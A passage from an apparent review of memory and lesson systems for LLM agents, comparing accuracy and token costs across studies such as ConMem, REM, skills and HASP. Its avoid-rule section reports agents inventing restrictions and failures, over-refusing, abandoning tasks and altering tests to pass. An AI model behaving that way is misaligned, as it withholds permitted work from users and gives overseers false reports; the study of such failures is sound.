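In this invented case, the short versions of all four cards would have taken only 250 tokens. The procedure doesn't include that option, and it would drop card D even if D fitted the task best. Shortening is also risky, because cards with only a cue or only the supporting knowledge were little better than no cards in the HippoSpark experiments. The sections also vary by agent: planners get more of the state and plan sections, executors get more of the execution and evaluation sections, and evaluators get more of the criteria for judging an answer.

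Tan and colleagues set the memory budget at a high percentile of the amount of card text the system would naturally insert in calibration runs. If they choose the 95th percentile from 1,000 samples, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the text will exceed the budget on at most 9.3% of similar tasks. This limits how often the system has to cut card text, but it doesn't show how much is useful. They report no tests with larger or smaller budgets, which would have been worthwhile because ReasoningBank got its best result with its smallest amount of memory.

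### What the links add to accuracy

The tests of ConMem used the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B in the multi-agent frameworks AutoGen, CAMEL and MacNet. The tasks were factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, programming problems from KodCode and 60 planning puzzles. ConMem wrote cards during the run, so each task could use only cards from earlier tasks. After each answer, the system could check against the benchmark whether the answer was right. This makes its lessons better founded than those of ReasoningBank, which relies on a judge's estimate of whether an answer is correct.

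The table gives the average score over the four benchmarks.

| Memory | AutoGen | CAMEL | MacNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.97 | 45.54 | 42.45 |
| SimpleMem | 46.87 | 47.50 | 46.41 |
| LatentMem | 57.38 | 55.46 | 53.54 |
| ReMe | 57.46 | 55.68 | 55.33 |
| ConMem | 58.33 | 56.42 | 55.35 |

With AutoGen, ConMem scored higher than no memory by 14.4 points on TriviaQA, 12.4 on KodCode, 11.1 on PopQA and 11.5 on planning. But Tan and colleagues took the no-memory and LatentMem scores from an earlier paper by another group, so unnoticed differences between the two sets of experiments could explain part of the gain.

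The ReMe scores come from ConMem's own experiments. ReMe also distils past runs into procedures and needs no training, but it returns its best matches as a plain list. ConMem beats it by 0.87, 0.74 and 0.02 points, which is a better guide to what the signs, links and budgeting add together. That lead isn't uniform, and ConMem has the highest score in five of the twelve pairings of a framework with a benchmark.

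Ablations on TriviaQA and KodCode are stronger evidence that the links help. Without the step that removes duplicates and resolves conflicts, ConMem's TriviaQA score with CAMEL fell by 3.3 points, the largest drop on that benchmark. With nearly 7,000 questions, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It would lower the score from 71.0% to 67.7%, slightly below ReMe's 68.0%. Accuracy also fell when the system stopped following links to related cards, especially on programming problems, where a repair often depends on a supporting procedure. There were further drops when the system stopped analysing failures, and when it analysed them but stored no negative cards. Tan and colleagues show most of these losses only in charts and interpret them as evidence that warnings and links both contribute.

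ConMem's effect on token use is unknown, because Tan and colleagues report neither the average length of the inserted text nor the tokens used per task. The abstract mentions a reduction of over 80% in planning overhead, but this appears to be the share of candidate cards that the system discards on planning tasks. The system itself added many of those candidates by following links, so discarding them saves nothing compared with a system that never adds them.

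ConMem also depends on supporting calls, which use six prompts to identify the task, compress the record, analyse a failure, write cards, judge links and merge cards. A single failed task could trigger all six. ConMem keeps writing cards throughout its run, so these calls continue after the library is first built. A lead of less than a point over ReMe is a weak reason to adopt ConMem on a small budget of calls.

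### RSMeM: notes on failed tool calls

In *RSMeM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that use 104 tools to answer multiple-choice questions about satellite data. One typical mistake is to report brightness temperature, the raw reading from a thermal sensor, when the question asks for land surface temperature. After a failure, a model writes a note of three to five sentences. For this mistake, the instruction is to correct for how strongly the surface emits heat before comparing temperatures with a threshold.

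A run counts as a failure if simple rules detect a missing or invalid answer, an empty response, a refusal, or wording that suggests a guess. The rules need no answer key, but a confident wrong answer can pass all of them. Before the model writes its note, the software shortens the record, for instance by keeping the first three and last two items of a long list, but allows more space for error messages.

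RSMeM stores each note under the question that produced it and supplies the note only when the agent attempts that question again. Wu and colleagues chose this design to keep unrelated failures from interfering. The notes are therefore more like Reflexion's than like strategy cards, and the experiments don't show that a constraint learned on one question helps with another.

The system also has 64 task cards, each with a title, a definition and suggested steps. These apply to new questions, but three remote-sensing experts wrote them from handbooks and surveys, not from agents' runs. RSMeM retrieves the best-matching card if its score passes a low threshold of 0.2. For a question about surface temperatures in the Okavango Delta, it retrieved a card on urban growth. The agent noticed the mismatch and relied on its failure note instead.

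### What the 6% and the 1% measure

On the Earth-Bench benchmark, RSMeM raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 51.82% to 57.89%, a gain of 15 questions out of 247. Both results come from three rounds, in which the agent retries the questions it hasn't solved. The baseline, EarthAgent, retries without notes or cards.

The claim of less than 1% in extra "experience tokens" covers only the tokens the model generates when it writes failure notes. Wu and colleagues divide these by all the tokens the model generates, which gives 0.35% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and up to 1.4% for Qwen3-32B. The count leaves out the records the model reads before it writes a note, the notes and cards the agent reads afterwards, and the extra rounds.

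Wu and colleagues report another token figure in their main results, which rises from 6.23 to 6.97. They describe this as a small increase in token use, but they define the figure as accuracy divided by the base-10 logarithm of the total number of tokens, so a higher value is better. Working backwards from that definition gives an approximate token total for each set-up.

| DeepSeek-V3.2 with | Rounds | Accuracy | Implied total tokens |
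|---|---|---|---|
| No cards or notes | 1 | 48.18% | 110 million |
| Expert cards | 1 | 51.82% | 110 million |
| No cards or notes | 3 | 51.82% | 210 million |
| Failure notes | 3 | 53.44% | 190 million |
| Expert cards and failure notes | 3 | 57.89% | 200 million |

By this estimate, RSMeM used no more tokens than three rounds without it, a better result than the 1% claim suggests. But it used nearly twice as many as a single round. Adding the failure notes alone to three plain rounds raised the score by only 1.6 points, or four questions, and by one question with Qwen3-8B.

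The expert cards are more promising for a small budget. In a single round, they matched the accuracy of three plain rounds with about half the tokens. Adding failure notes and two more rounds raised accuracy by another six points. Some of that gain may come from the extra rounds rather than the notes, because the published figures for expert cards alone cover only one round.

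## REM: a 270-token record of a past bug fix

REM (Reusable Experience Memory) takes the record of one bug fix and uses it on a different bug in the same software project, whereas RSMeM reuses its failure notes only when the same question comes up again. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, of Amazon and Yale, tested the method on coding agents, which read a bug report, search the project's code, edit it and run tests. An attempt takes about 70 turns, so the length of a stored record matters more than it would for a single answer.

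### From transcript to document

The transcript of a finished run holds 55,000 to 170,000 tokens. Software first makes it about fifteen times shorter by dropping the results of tool calls, such as file contents and test output, and keeping the agent's own text and commands. A model then reads the shortened transcript once and fills in fixed fields for files, functions, root cause, fix and tests. A simple program arranges the fields under four headings, producing a document that averages 270 tokens.

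Here is what a document might look like for a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The bug made a drop-down list in a form show the same option several times. The document's wording is invented.

| Heading | Content |
|---|---|
| Localize | `apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield()` in `django/forms/models.py` filters the options. |
| Understand | The filter joins two database tables. The join returns an option once for each matching row in the second table, so the list repeats it. |
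| Fix | Replace the join with a subquery that only asks whether a match exists. |
| Verify | Build a form whose filter matches one option twice, and check that the list shows it once. |

A strategy card normally leaves out file and function names. REM keeps them because the document is meant for reuse in the same project, where the agent can use them to work out where to look. The document has no trigger or avoid-rule. Software searches the whole text, so the description of the bug serves as the trigger.

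Chen and colleagues chose the fields by hand for their main tests. They also had one model propose fields from nine past runs and a second model score the resulting documents for qualities such as coverage and how easy they were to tell apart. The first proposal, which passed, dropped the list of files the agent had only read and added the bug's description and error messages. The same procedure produced ten fields for database queries, but the experiments don't show whether those fields help an agent.

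### Finding the document and showing the edits once

For a new bug, the software compares the embedding of the bug report with those of all stored documents. A model reads the five nearest and must pick the one most likely to be related, even if none fits. The agent reads that document as its first action.

The system picked the related run for 66.7% of bugs with the hand-chosen fields and 68.7% with the model's fields. LangMem, the best of four existing memory systems on this measure, scored 55.6% in an earlier test by another group. With the hand-chosen fields, embeddings alone found the right run for 65.7% of bugs, so the extra model call added only one correct match out of 99. With the model's fields, the call added six.

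REM also stores a longer record of the edits and checks from the past run, up to 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens). The software adds this record to the prompt only when a test first fails, ignoring the agent's work on its own test files, and removes it after one turn. Chen and colleagues didn't want a long record of another bug's fix to influence every later decision. The record sits at the end of the prompt, so removing it leaves the cached text before it unchanged. A failed test triggered the record in 58% of runs.

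### How closely the bugs are related

The test bugs come from SWE-ContextBench, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues introduced in *SWE Context Bench* (2026). They started with 1,100 bug-fixing tasks from existing benchmarks and found 376 related tasks by following the links between bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. Chen and colleagues used the smaller Lite version, which has 300 past runs and 99 new tasks from 12 Python projects.

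Some of the pairs are very close. By Zhu and colleagues' counts, at least 113 of the 376 related tasks share a pull request with the earlier task, so the same set of code changes fixed both bugs. An agent that solved the first bug may already have written much of the code for the second. The counts don't cover the 99 Lite tasks separately, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how similar the fixes were. In ordinary use, few agents will have such a useful past run for every new bug.

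The past runs can also contain fixes that don't work. Zhu and colleagues kept every run without checking its fix, because they wanted the collection to resemble real development. Chen and colleagues nonetheless call the runs solved. A REM document may therefore describe a failed fix as if it had worked.

### Results on 99 bugs

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had up to 100 turns per bug. A bug counts as fixed if the agent's code passes hidden tests. The table compares REM with an agent that has no memory and with simpler ways of supplying a past run. In the "related run" rows, the experimenters supplied the run that the benchmark marks as related, so retrieval couldn't fail.

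Costs are in weighted tokens. A fresh input token counts as 1, a token written to the cache as 1.25, a token read from the cache as 0.1 and an output token as 5, in line with Anthropic's prices for the model. The last column gives the share of supplied file, function and class names that the agent used.

| Text supplied | Rounds | Bugs fixed | Weighted tokens per bug | Turns | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
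| None | 3 | 24.9% | 452,000 | 70.4 | n/a |
| Summary of an unrelated run | 1 | 23.2% | 431,000 | 72.0 | 3.4% |
| Summary chosen by the agent | 1 | 24.2% | 484,000 | 68.6 | 52.5% |
| Summary of the related run | 1 | 23.2% | 378,000 | 67.4 | 45.7% |
| Transcript chosen by the agent | 1 | 22.2% | 637,000 | 66.3 | 26.7% |
| Transcript of the related run | 1 | 24.2% | 768,000 | 49.9 | 27.2% |
| Longer document on the related run | 1 | 26.3% | 463,000 | 74.5 | 64.7% |
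| REM, document only | 3 | 26.9% | 374,000 | 65.5 | 69.1% |
| REM, document and edit record | 3 | 27.6% | 374,000 | 64.6 | 50.3% |

The agent with REM fixed the bug in eight more of 297 attempts than the agent without memory, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. In 20 of the paired attempts only the agent with REM fixed the bug, and in 12 only the agent without memory did. If memory made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time (p = 0.22), so the experiment doesn't establish that REM helps the agent fix more bugs.

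Chen and colleagues rely instead on REM's lead in all three rounds, by 27 bugs to 23, 29 to 26 and 26 to 25. But the pairing of REM rounds with rounds without memory is arbitrary, and REM's worst round equals the best one without memory. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 1,200 independent pairs of attempts, if the two set-ups disagree as often as they did here.

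The 17% fall in token use is much better supported. The average per bug ranged from 443,000 to 459,000 weighted tokens in the rounds without memory, and from 356,000 to 388,000 in the rounds with REM. Average time per bug also fell, from 11.9 minutes to 8.8. With REM, the agent used about 25% fewer weighted tokens per fixed bug, or 17% fewer if the difference in bugs fixed is only chance.

### Summaries and whole transcripts

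None of the summaries or transcripts clearly helped, even when they came from the related run. The agent fixed 22 to 24 bugs with them and 23 to 26 without memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that the form of the record matters more than whether the system finds the right one. With the longer document, which added cautions and test commands and came to about 540 tokens, the agent fixed 26 bugs in a single round. That result is consistent with their conclusion, but a difference of two or three bugs is too small to confirm it.

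The results on token use fit the conclusion less well. A plain summary of the related run used 378,000 weighted tokens per bug, almost as few as REM, so the reduction doesn't depend on the four headings. The longer document didn't reduce token use. Runs with it took four more turns than runs without memory, perhaps because its cautions and test commands prompted extra checks, but a single round isn't enough to confirm that.

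Zhu and colleagues, however, found that summaries helped. On the same 99 bugs, also with Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of the related run raised the share fixed from 26.3% to 34.3%, while whole transcripts raised it only to 27.3%. When the agent had to choose a summary itself, it fixed 22.2%, fewer than with no summary. Zhu and colleagues ran the model in Claude Code, whereas Chen and colleagues used an agent built with other software. The eight-point gain from summaries did not appear with Chen and colleagues' agent, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the summaries alone.

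Zhu and colleagues tested summaries of the related run with five models on all 376 related tasks. Every model's fix rate rose, by 1.1 to 5.3 points, and the cost per task fell by 13% to 45%. The tests assumed a search that always finds the related run, but the results support the idea that a few hundred well-chosen tokens can save an agent much of its searching.

To explain REM's advantage, Chen and colleagues checked how many names from the supplied text appeared in the agent's own writing and commands. They excluded names the agent had also found in the matching run without memory. The agent used 69.1% of the names in REM's document, 45.7% of those in summaries of the related run, and about 27% of those in whole transcripts.

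Comparing REM's document with the summaries is reasonable because both are short and contain about ten names. The transcript is harder to compare because it contains about 68 names, so a lower share is expected. The agent used 18 names from the transcript and between seven and eight from REM's document. Using a larger share of the names also doesn't reliably lead to a fix. With summaries and transcripts, successful runs used a slightly larger share than failed ones, 42% against 38%, but with REM the difference was in the other direction and small enough to be chance.

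*VibeMemBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of coding tasks from 90 software projects, provides stronger evidence against long records. On one task, a 334-line record from a memory system reduced a model's successes from four out of four attempts to none, while a one-line record left all four intact. Deleting random lines from harmful records recovered almost as many successes as deleting the old instructions that many of them contained (0.48 per case against 0.60), so most of the harm probably came from the amount of text.

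### The cost of rereading

The caching arithmetic used earlier for a strategy card also estimates how much each record adds to a run. Over 65 turns, REM's document adds 270 × (1.25 + 0.1 × 64), or about 2,100 weighted tokens. The agent saw only about half of each related transcript, roughly 54,000 tokens, because its file reader limited how much it could read. Over 50 turns, that text adds 54,000 × 6.15, or about 332,000 weighted tokens.

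The measured cost rose by 316,000, from 452,000 without memory to 768,000 with the transcript. The estimate is closer to this increase than such rough arithmetic would normally get. The runs with transcripts were also 20 turns shorter, which should have cut the cost of the agent's own work by 130,000 to 225,000, so something else must have added a similar amount. The cache may have expired during slow tests, for example, or the agent may have written more at each turn. The estimate also assumes that the agent opened the transcript on its first turn. Still, it shows why a transcript can raise the total cost even when it saves the agent 20 turns.

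Rereading cached tokens costs less on newer models. Anthropic charges 0.05 times the input price for cache reads on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. At these rates, the same calculation gives the following weighted token counts.

| Text in the prompt | Reads at 0.1 | Reads at 0.05 | Reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 tokens for 65 turns | 2,100 | 1,200 | 800 |
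| 54,000 tokens for 50 turns | 332,000 | 200,000 | 134,000 |

Even at the lowest price, the transcript adds more than a third to what REM's agent spent on a whole bug. The document adds less than 1% at any of these prices, so its effect on cost depends mainly on whether it makes the run shorter or longer.

REM's runs took 8% fewer turns. That would save 8% if cost were proportional to turns, and could save up to 16% because the model rereads everything so far on each turn, which makes the rereading cost grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. Fewer turns therefore explain at least about half of the measured 17% saving, and possibly nearly all of it.

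Building the library is cheap by comparison. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, reading a shortened transcript and writing the document would cost 1.5 to 4 cents, or $5 to $12 for all 300. REM saves about 23 cents per bug, so the library would pay for itself after 20 to 50 bugs. This assumes the agent had to do the original 300 tasks anyway.

### The document does most of the work

The document alone fixed 26.9% of bugs at the same cost as the full system, and their totals differed by two bugs in 297 attempts. Chen and colleagues tried two other ways of using the edit record.

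| Edit record | Bugs fixed | Weighted tokens per bug | p, compared with REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 26.9% | 374,000 | 0.82 |
| Shown at the first edit to the code | 25.3% | 423,000 | 0.17 |
| Shown after a failed test, then kept | 24.9% | 353,000 | 0.08 |
| Shown after a failed test, then removed (REM) | 27.6% | 374,000 | n/a |

None of the differences is statistically established. The third row comes closest, and its loss of 2.7 points would cancel REM's advantage over no memory. Similarly, in HippoSpark's tests with Qwen3-32B, cards left in the solution did no better on average than no cards. But the best version of the record adds at most a fraction of a point to the document alone, and it needs software that detects failed tests and edits the prompt during a run, so the document alone is the better choice on a small budget.

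### Stronger models did worse with the document

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with four other models. The percentages below are from one round per model, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the first round.

| Model | No memory | Document only | Document and edit record | Longer document on the related run | Cost change with document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% | −14% |
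| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% | −17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% | −18% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% | +8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% | −1% |

The three weaker models improved or stayed level in every one of these conditions. The two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points in each, and the largest loss came when Sonnet 5 kept the edit record in its prompt. With only the document, Opus 4.8 fixed eight fewer bugs, and each fixed bug cost about 31% more. Without memory, it had needed only 24.5 turns per bug, so a note on where to look could save it little searching.

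Bad retrieval can't fully explain the losses, because both models also did worse when given the document on the related run. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model would have found the bug by its own reasoning, and that the document distracts it from doing so. Alternatively, the documents may not have been good enough. Zhu and colleagues collected the past runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were given a weaker model's account of a fix that nobody had checked. Supplying the related run doesn't remove that problem. Testing each model with documents from its own successful runs would help separate the two explanations.

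The pattern also rests on very few runs. Every comparison for a model uses the same single round without memory as its baseline, so if Opus 4.8 was lucky in that round, every memory condition would look like a loss. A drop of eight bugs is larger than the variation between Sonnet 4.5's rounds, but Sonnet 5's loss of two bugs with the document alone is well within that variation.

*VibeMemBench* has more runs per task and finds no such pattern across models. It gave five models a short record of a related past fix that had already helped another model on the same task. Each model attempted each of the 111 tasks four times.

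| Model | Solved without memory | Change with the record |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | +2.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | +4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | +1.1 |

All five models took fewer steps with the record, but the change in tasks solved was within the margin of error for each. Ability did seem to matter within individual tasks. In 64 cases, the same record from a memory system helped either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.7-Code and harmed the other. In 61 of them, the model that gained was the one that had done worse on that task without memory. Some of this is automatic, because a model that solved a task in all four attempts can't improve, and one that was lucky the first time will probably do worse the second. A model's earlier successes on a task correctly predicted whether a record would help or harm it only 56.5%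 of the time.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026), a study of IBM's tip system, found almost the opposite of REM's pattern. Each model wrote guidelines from its own runs on AppWorld, using the benchmark's results to tell which runs had succeeded. Five models then received all of their guidelines, and none did worse. The strong models could use a long list, with GPT-5.5 rising from 92.3% to 95.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 79.8% to 89.3%. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but did better with a shorter list, reaching 55.4% with about 29 selected ones.

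Jayaram and colleagues' set-up differs from REM's in ways that should favour strong models. Their guidelines cover habits that recur across tasks, such as fetching every page of a list, and come from the same model with reliable labels. They found that between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes hardly changed. They treat a difference of less than about five tasks as noise. By that standard, most of the gains and several of the losses in the five-model test of REM would count as noise.

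Memory has produced large gains on the same 99 bugs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in another coding agent, which fixed 44.4% of the bugs without memory. Three existing memory systems raised this to between 50.5% and 59.6%. Memorix, which prepares a set of files for each project in advance and lets the agent browse them, reached 64.6%. Half of its 20 extra fixes were in SymPy, an algebra library. Memorix cost 9.9 cents per bug, including the preparation of the files, compared with 8.9 cents without memory.

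Without memory, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores only three points below Opus 4.8, yet one gained up to 20 points from memory and the other lost eight. Chen and colleagues recommend a short trial without memory to decide whether to give a model memory. These results suggest the trial also needs runs with memory, using the same agent software and the documents the agent would receive.

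## Do lessons from failures help? Tests of avoid-rules

Few experiments measure what lessons from failed runs add. ReasoningBank's gain from failed runs could be due to chance, and the TRS experiments did not include a test of the library without its failure cards. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of failed runs among the source runs. When every source run had failed, agents did worse with the resulting cards than with no card.

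### Five past runs, from all successes to all failures

Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each task, they took sets of five past runs, in six mixes ranging from five successes to five failures, and turned each set into two kinds of memory. A workflow memory is a cleaned-up record that keeps the order of events. A skill is a short file distilled from the same runs that covers when to use it, which steps to follow, which failures to avoid and how to check the result. This makes a skill similar to a strategy card with avoid-rules. The agent then attempted the same task again, normally five times per condition.

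The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from SkillsBench and from two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Terminal-Bench Pro. The table shows success rates averaged over the six pairings of agent and benchmark. Without memory, the average was 53.0%.

| Source runs | Workflow memory | Skill | Skill, writer not told which runs succeeded |
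|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 56.8% | 73.8% | 65.5% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 57.4% | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 60.2% | 68.3% | 52.8% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 58.0% | 65.7% | 48.2% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 51.0% | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 failures | 46.2% | 45.7% | 41.0% |

Skills from five successes had the best average and the highest score in four of the six pairings. In the other two, Codex did slightly better when the mix included one or two failures. Skills from failures alone scored lower than using no memory in all six pairings, by 2.3 to 10.9 points. Replacing one of the five failures with a success raised the average by 17 points, more than replacing the other four did in total.

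This doesn't show that failures are useless, because the budget was fixed at five runs and every failure took the place of a success, whereas ReasoningBank adds failures to the successes it already has. The prompt also asked for a list of steps and told the writer to pick the most reliable approach, even when all five runs had failed. A failure-only skill therefore included steps from failed runs, and those steps may have done more harm than the warnings. Because the agent retried the same task, the results also provide little evidence about transfer to new ones.

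The last column matters for any system that has to guess whether a run succeeded. When two of the five runs were failures, hiding the outcomes removed the skill's entire benefit. Some of that loss may have come from the prompt, which also changed to warn the writer not to assume that any run had succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini's success rate fell from 79.2% to 42.3% with outcomes hidden, even when all five runs were successes and the writer had no failures to mistake for successes.

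### What the skill format adds

Skills outperformed workflow memories made from the same runs in every mix of runs except the one with five failures. Jiang and colleagues also compared single runs across 528 task-mix combinations. The agent succeeded in 61.9% with a skill, 59.1% without memory and 55.9% with a workflow memory. They put the skill's lead over workflow memory at 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 528 combinations come from only 88 tasks, each counted six times. The skill's lead over no memory could be due to chance.

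According to a model that compared the transcripts, skills helped mainly by giving the agent a usable procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely by supplying a missing fact (4.5%). Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. Skills did little to reduce deeper problems. Wrong algorithms accounted for 8.3% of outcomes without memory and 7.4% with skills, and failure to run the code to check it accounted for 12.5% and 11.7%. In another 10% of runs, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill.

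Brevity alone doesn't explain the advantage of skills. On 26 Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini scored 47.7% with a short plan written from the task instruction, 50.0% without memory and 79.2% with a skill. However, skills used more tokens than workflow memory. On 83 tasks with complete records, runs with skills averaged 521,500 tokens and a 69.6% success rate, while runs with workflow memory averaged 426,200 tokens and 64.8%. Skills therefore used about 14% more tokens per solved task than workflow memory.

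### Failure lessons and success lessons on new tasks

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests both kinds of lesson on tasks the agent hasn't seen. GPT-5.5 worked through streams of requests. Each request required several tools, which the model first had to find with a search function. After every 20 tasks, the model reviewed its runs and updated two lists of up to ten lessons, one of effective behaviour to repeat and one of ineffective behaviour to avoid or improve. A failed run could add to the first list if part of it had gone well. The model never saw the correct answers.

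Each row covers 720 tasks.

| Lessons in the prompt | Correct answers | Required tools found | Correct tool calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 |
| From failures | 71.0% | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 |
| From successes | 72.2% | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 |
| Both | 73.2% | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 |

Failure lessons made the agent more thorough, while success lessons made it more efficient. In one task that needed ten pieces of evidence, the agent without memory searched once and used 20% of the required tools. The agent used 80% with either kind of lesson, but took ten turns with failure lessons and five with success lessons.

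All three memory conditions gave more correct answers than no memory, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Each list of lessons can reach about 5,000 tokens, and the agent rereads it at every turn. At that length, success lessons alone would add about 27,000 input tokens per task. Both lists together would add about 55,000, and their accuracy was one point higher than with success lessons alone, a difference that may not be real. Success lessons alone are therefore the better choice on a small budget.

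Lessons from failures helped here, whereas Jiang and colleagues' failure-only skills did harm. The reason may be that a short principle, unlike a skill, doesn't pass on a whole failed procedure. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) similarly found that condensed trajectories worked best when they came from successes and that, with DeepSeek-V3.2, abstract principles worked best when they came from failures.

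### Why an avoid-rule may fail

A lesson's source doesn't determine its wording. A failed run can produce a positive instruction, such as "open a container before putting something in it", and a person can write a prohibition without drawing on a failure. The experiments described so far vary the source. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested individual rules on coding agents. Every rule that helped was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that did harm was a positive directive.

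That result favours avoid-rules, but the rules also differ in the advice they give, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Random rules raised performance by 13.8 points on a subset of SWE-Bench-Verified, as much as rules chosen by experts, so some of the benefit may come from having rules in the prompt, whatever they say.

**A prohibition may give no alternative.** An agent told not to repeat a search still has to work out what to do next. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers some indirect support from outside agent tasks. When models played a person with a given attitude to risk, that attitude affected their answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that said where the attitude applied and what to do otherwise limited this more often than a bare prohibition. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), guidelines alone made several kinds of misbehaviour by coding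 agents worse, which the paper attributes to tools too coarse for the careful edits the guidelines required. Neither study tested the same lesson on an agent with and without an alternative, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

**The diagnosis of a failure may be wrong.** A guess can turn into a rule when an agent summarises its own work. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), agents whose prompt said "Some actions need approval" sometimes wrote summaries containing restrictions that nothing in the task supported. Making that sentence more precise cut the share of summaries with such restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models assigned to find and fix failures invented some failures and wrote rules against them.

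A wrong lesson can cause repeated failures. An early version of *Hippo* (2026), a memory system for web agents, stored advice to answer "N/A" if no code repository had more than 100 stars. The agent retrieved this advice for three related tasks and failed all 24 attempts, although suitable repositories existed. A later version stored instructions for sorting the repositories by stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Two parts of the system had changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lesson. It is unknown how often models misdiagnose failures when they write avoid-rules.

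**The rule may be too broad.** *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data-analysis tasks, some of which they should abandon because an earlier stage has failed. Telling GPT-6 Astra that it could stop raised its rate of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its rate of correct continuations from 82% to 67%. This instruction wasn't an avoid-rule, but a broad warning could also lead agents to abandon tasks they should continue.

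To limit this problem, *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives each avoid-rule a condition, an exception and an alternative. Under one rule, when a test exposes a bug in the code, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the task says the test is wrong. It should instead fix the code and rerun the test. Dai and Wang condensed 461 failure records into 15 such rules, and the agent loads only those for the type of action it is about to take.

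Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times each. Every task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that completed the task rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. This is the most direct evidence that avoid-rules learned from failures can work. But if no run counts as both abnormal and successful, the share of runs that behaved normally but didn't complete the task rose from 9% to 38%. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main limitation. They didn't test the rules without the exceptions or alternatives, so we don't know how much those fields contribute. The rules might also do more harm on tasks without traps.

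**The agent may ignore the rule.** *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a comparison in which agents complied with rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when a program called ContextCov turned the same rules into checks outside the model. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents become less likely to follow rules as they write more code in a session.

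### Skill Programs: failure lessons as code

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (HASP; Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) removes the model's choice about whether to follow a lesson by turning recurring failures into small programs with two parts. One part checks the agent's current state and the action it has just proposed, and the other replaces the action or adds a correction to the prompt.

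Suppose an agent has seen a list of search results and is about to answer a question without opening any of the pages. A text card would contain the advice to read the evidence first. The HASP program detects that the agent hasn't read anything and replaces the final answer with a command to read a page or search again. If the agent has already read the evidence, the program does nothing. Before a program enters the library, it must run without errors on sample situations.

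The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, without changing its parameters. In the last row, a second model chooses when more than one program could apply.

| Method | Web search | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without skills | 31.2% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Skills as text in the prompt | 20.5% | 32.8% | 61.2% |
| Skills as programs | 51.0% | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Programs chosen by a second model | 56.2% | 38.8% | 68.7% |

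On web search, text skills lowered the agent's accuracy by 10.7 points, while programs raised it by 19.8. Most of the programs that changed an action replaced an early final answer with another search. Much of the gain may therefore come from one simple lesson, which a fixed rule in the agent's software could also enforce. Programs beat text skills by only about three points on mathematics and two on programming.

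The programs also made each web question faster and less expensive to answer. Average use fell from 23,600 tokens to 20,000, delay from 11.8 seconds to 10.0, and estimated cost from 4.95 cents to 4.18. Because accuracy also rose, the cost per correct answer fell by almost half, from about 16 cents to 8. These figures are for programs without the second model, which Liu and colleagues called an average of 1.1 times per question when they included it. The figures also exclude the work of collecting failures and writing the programs.

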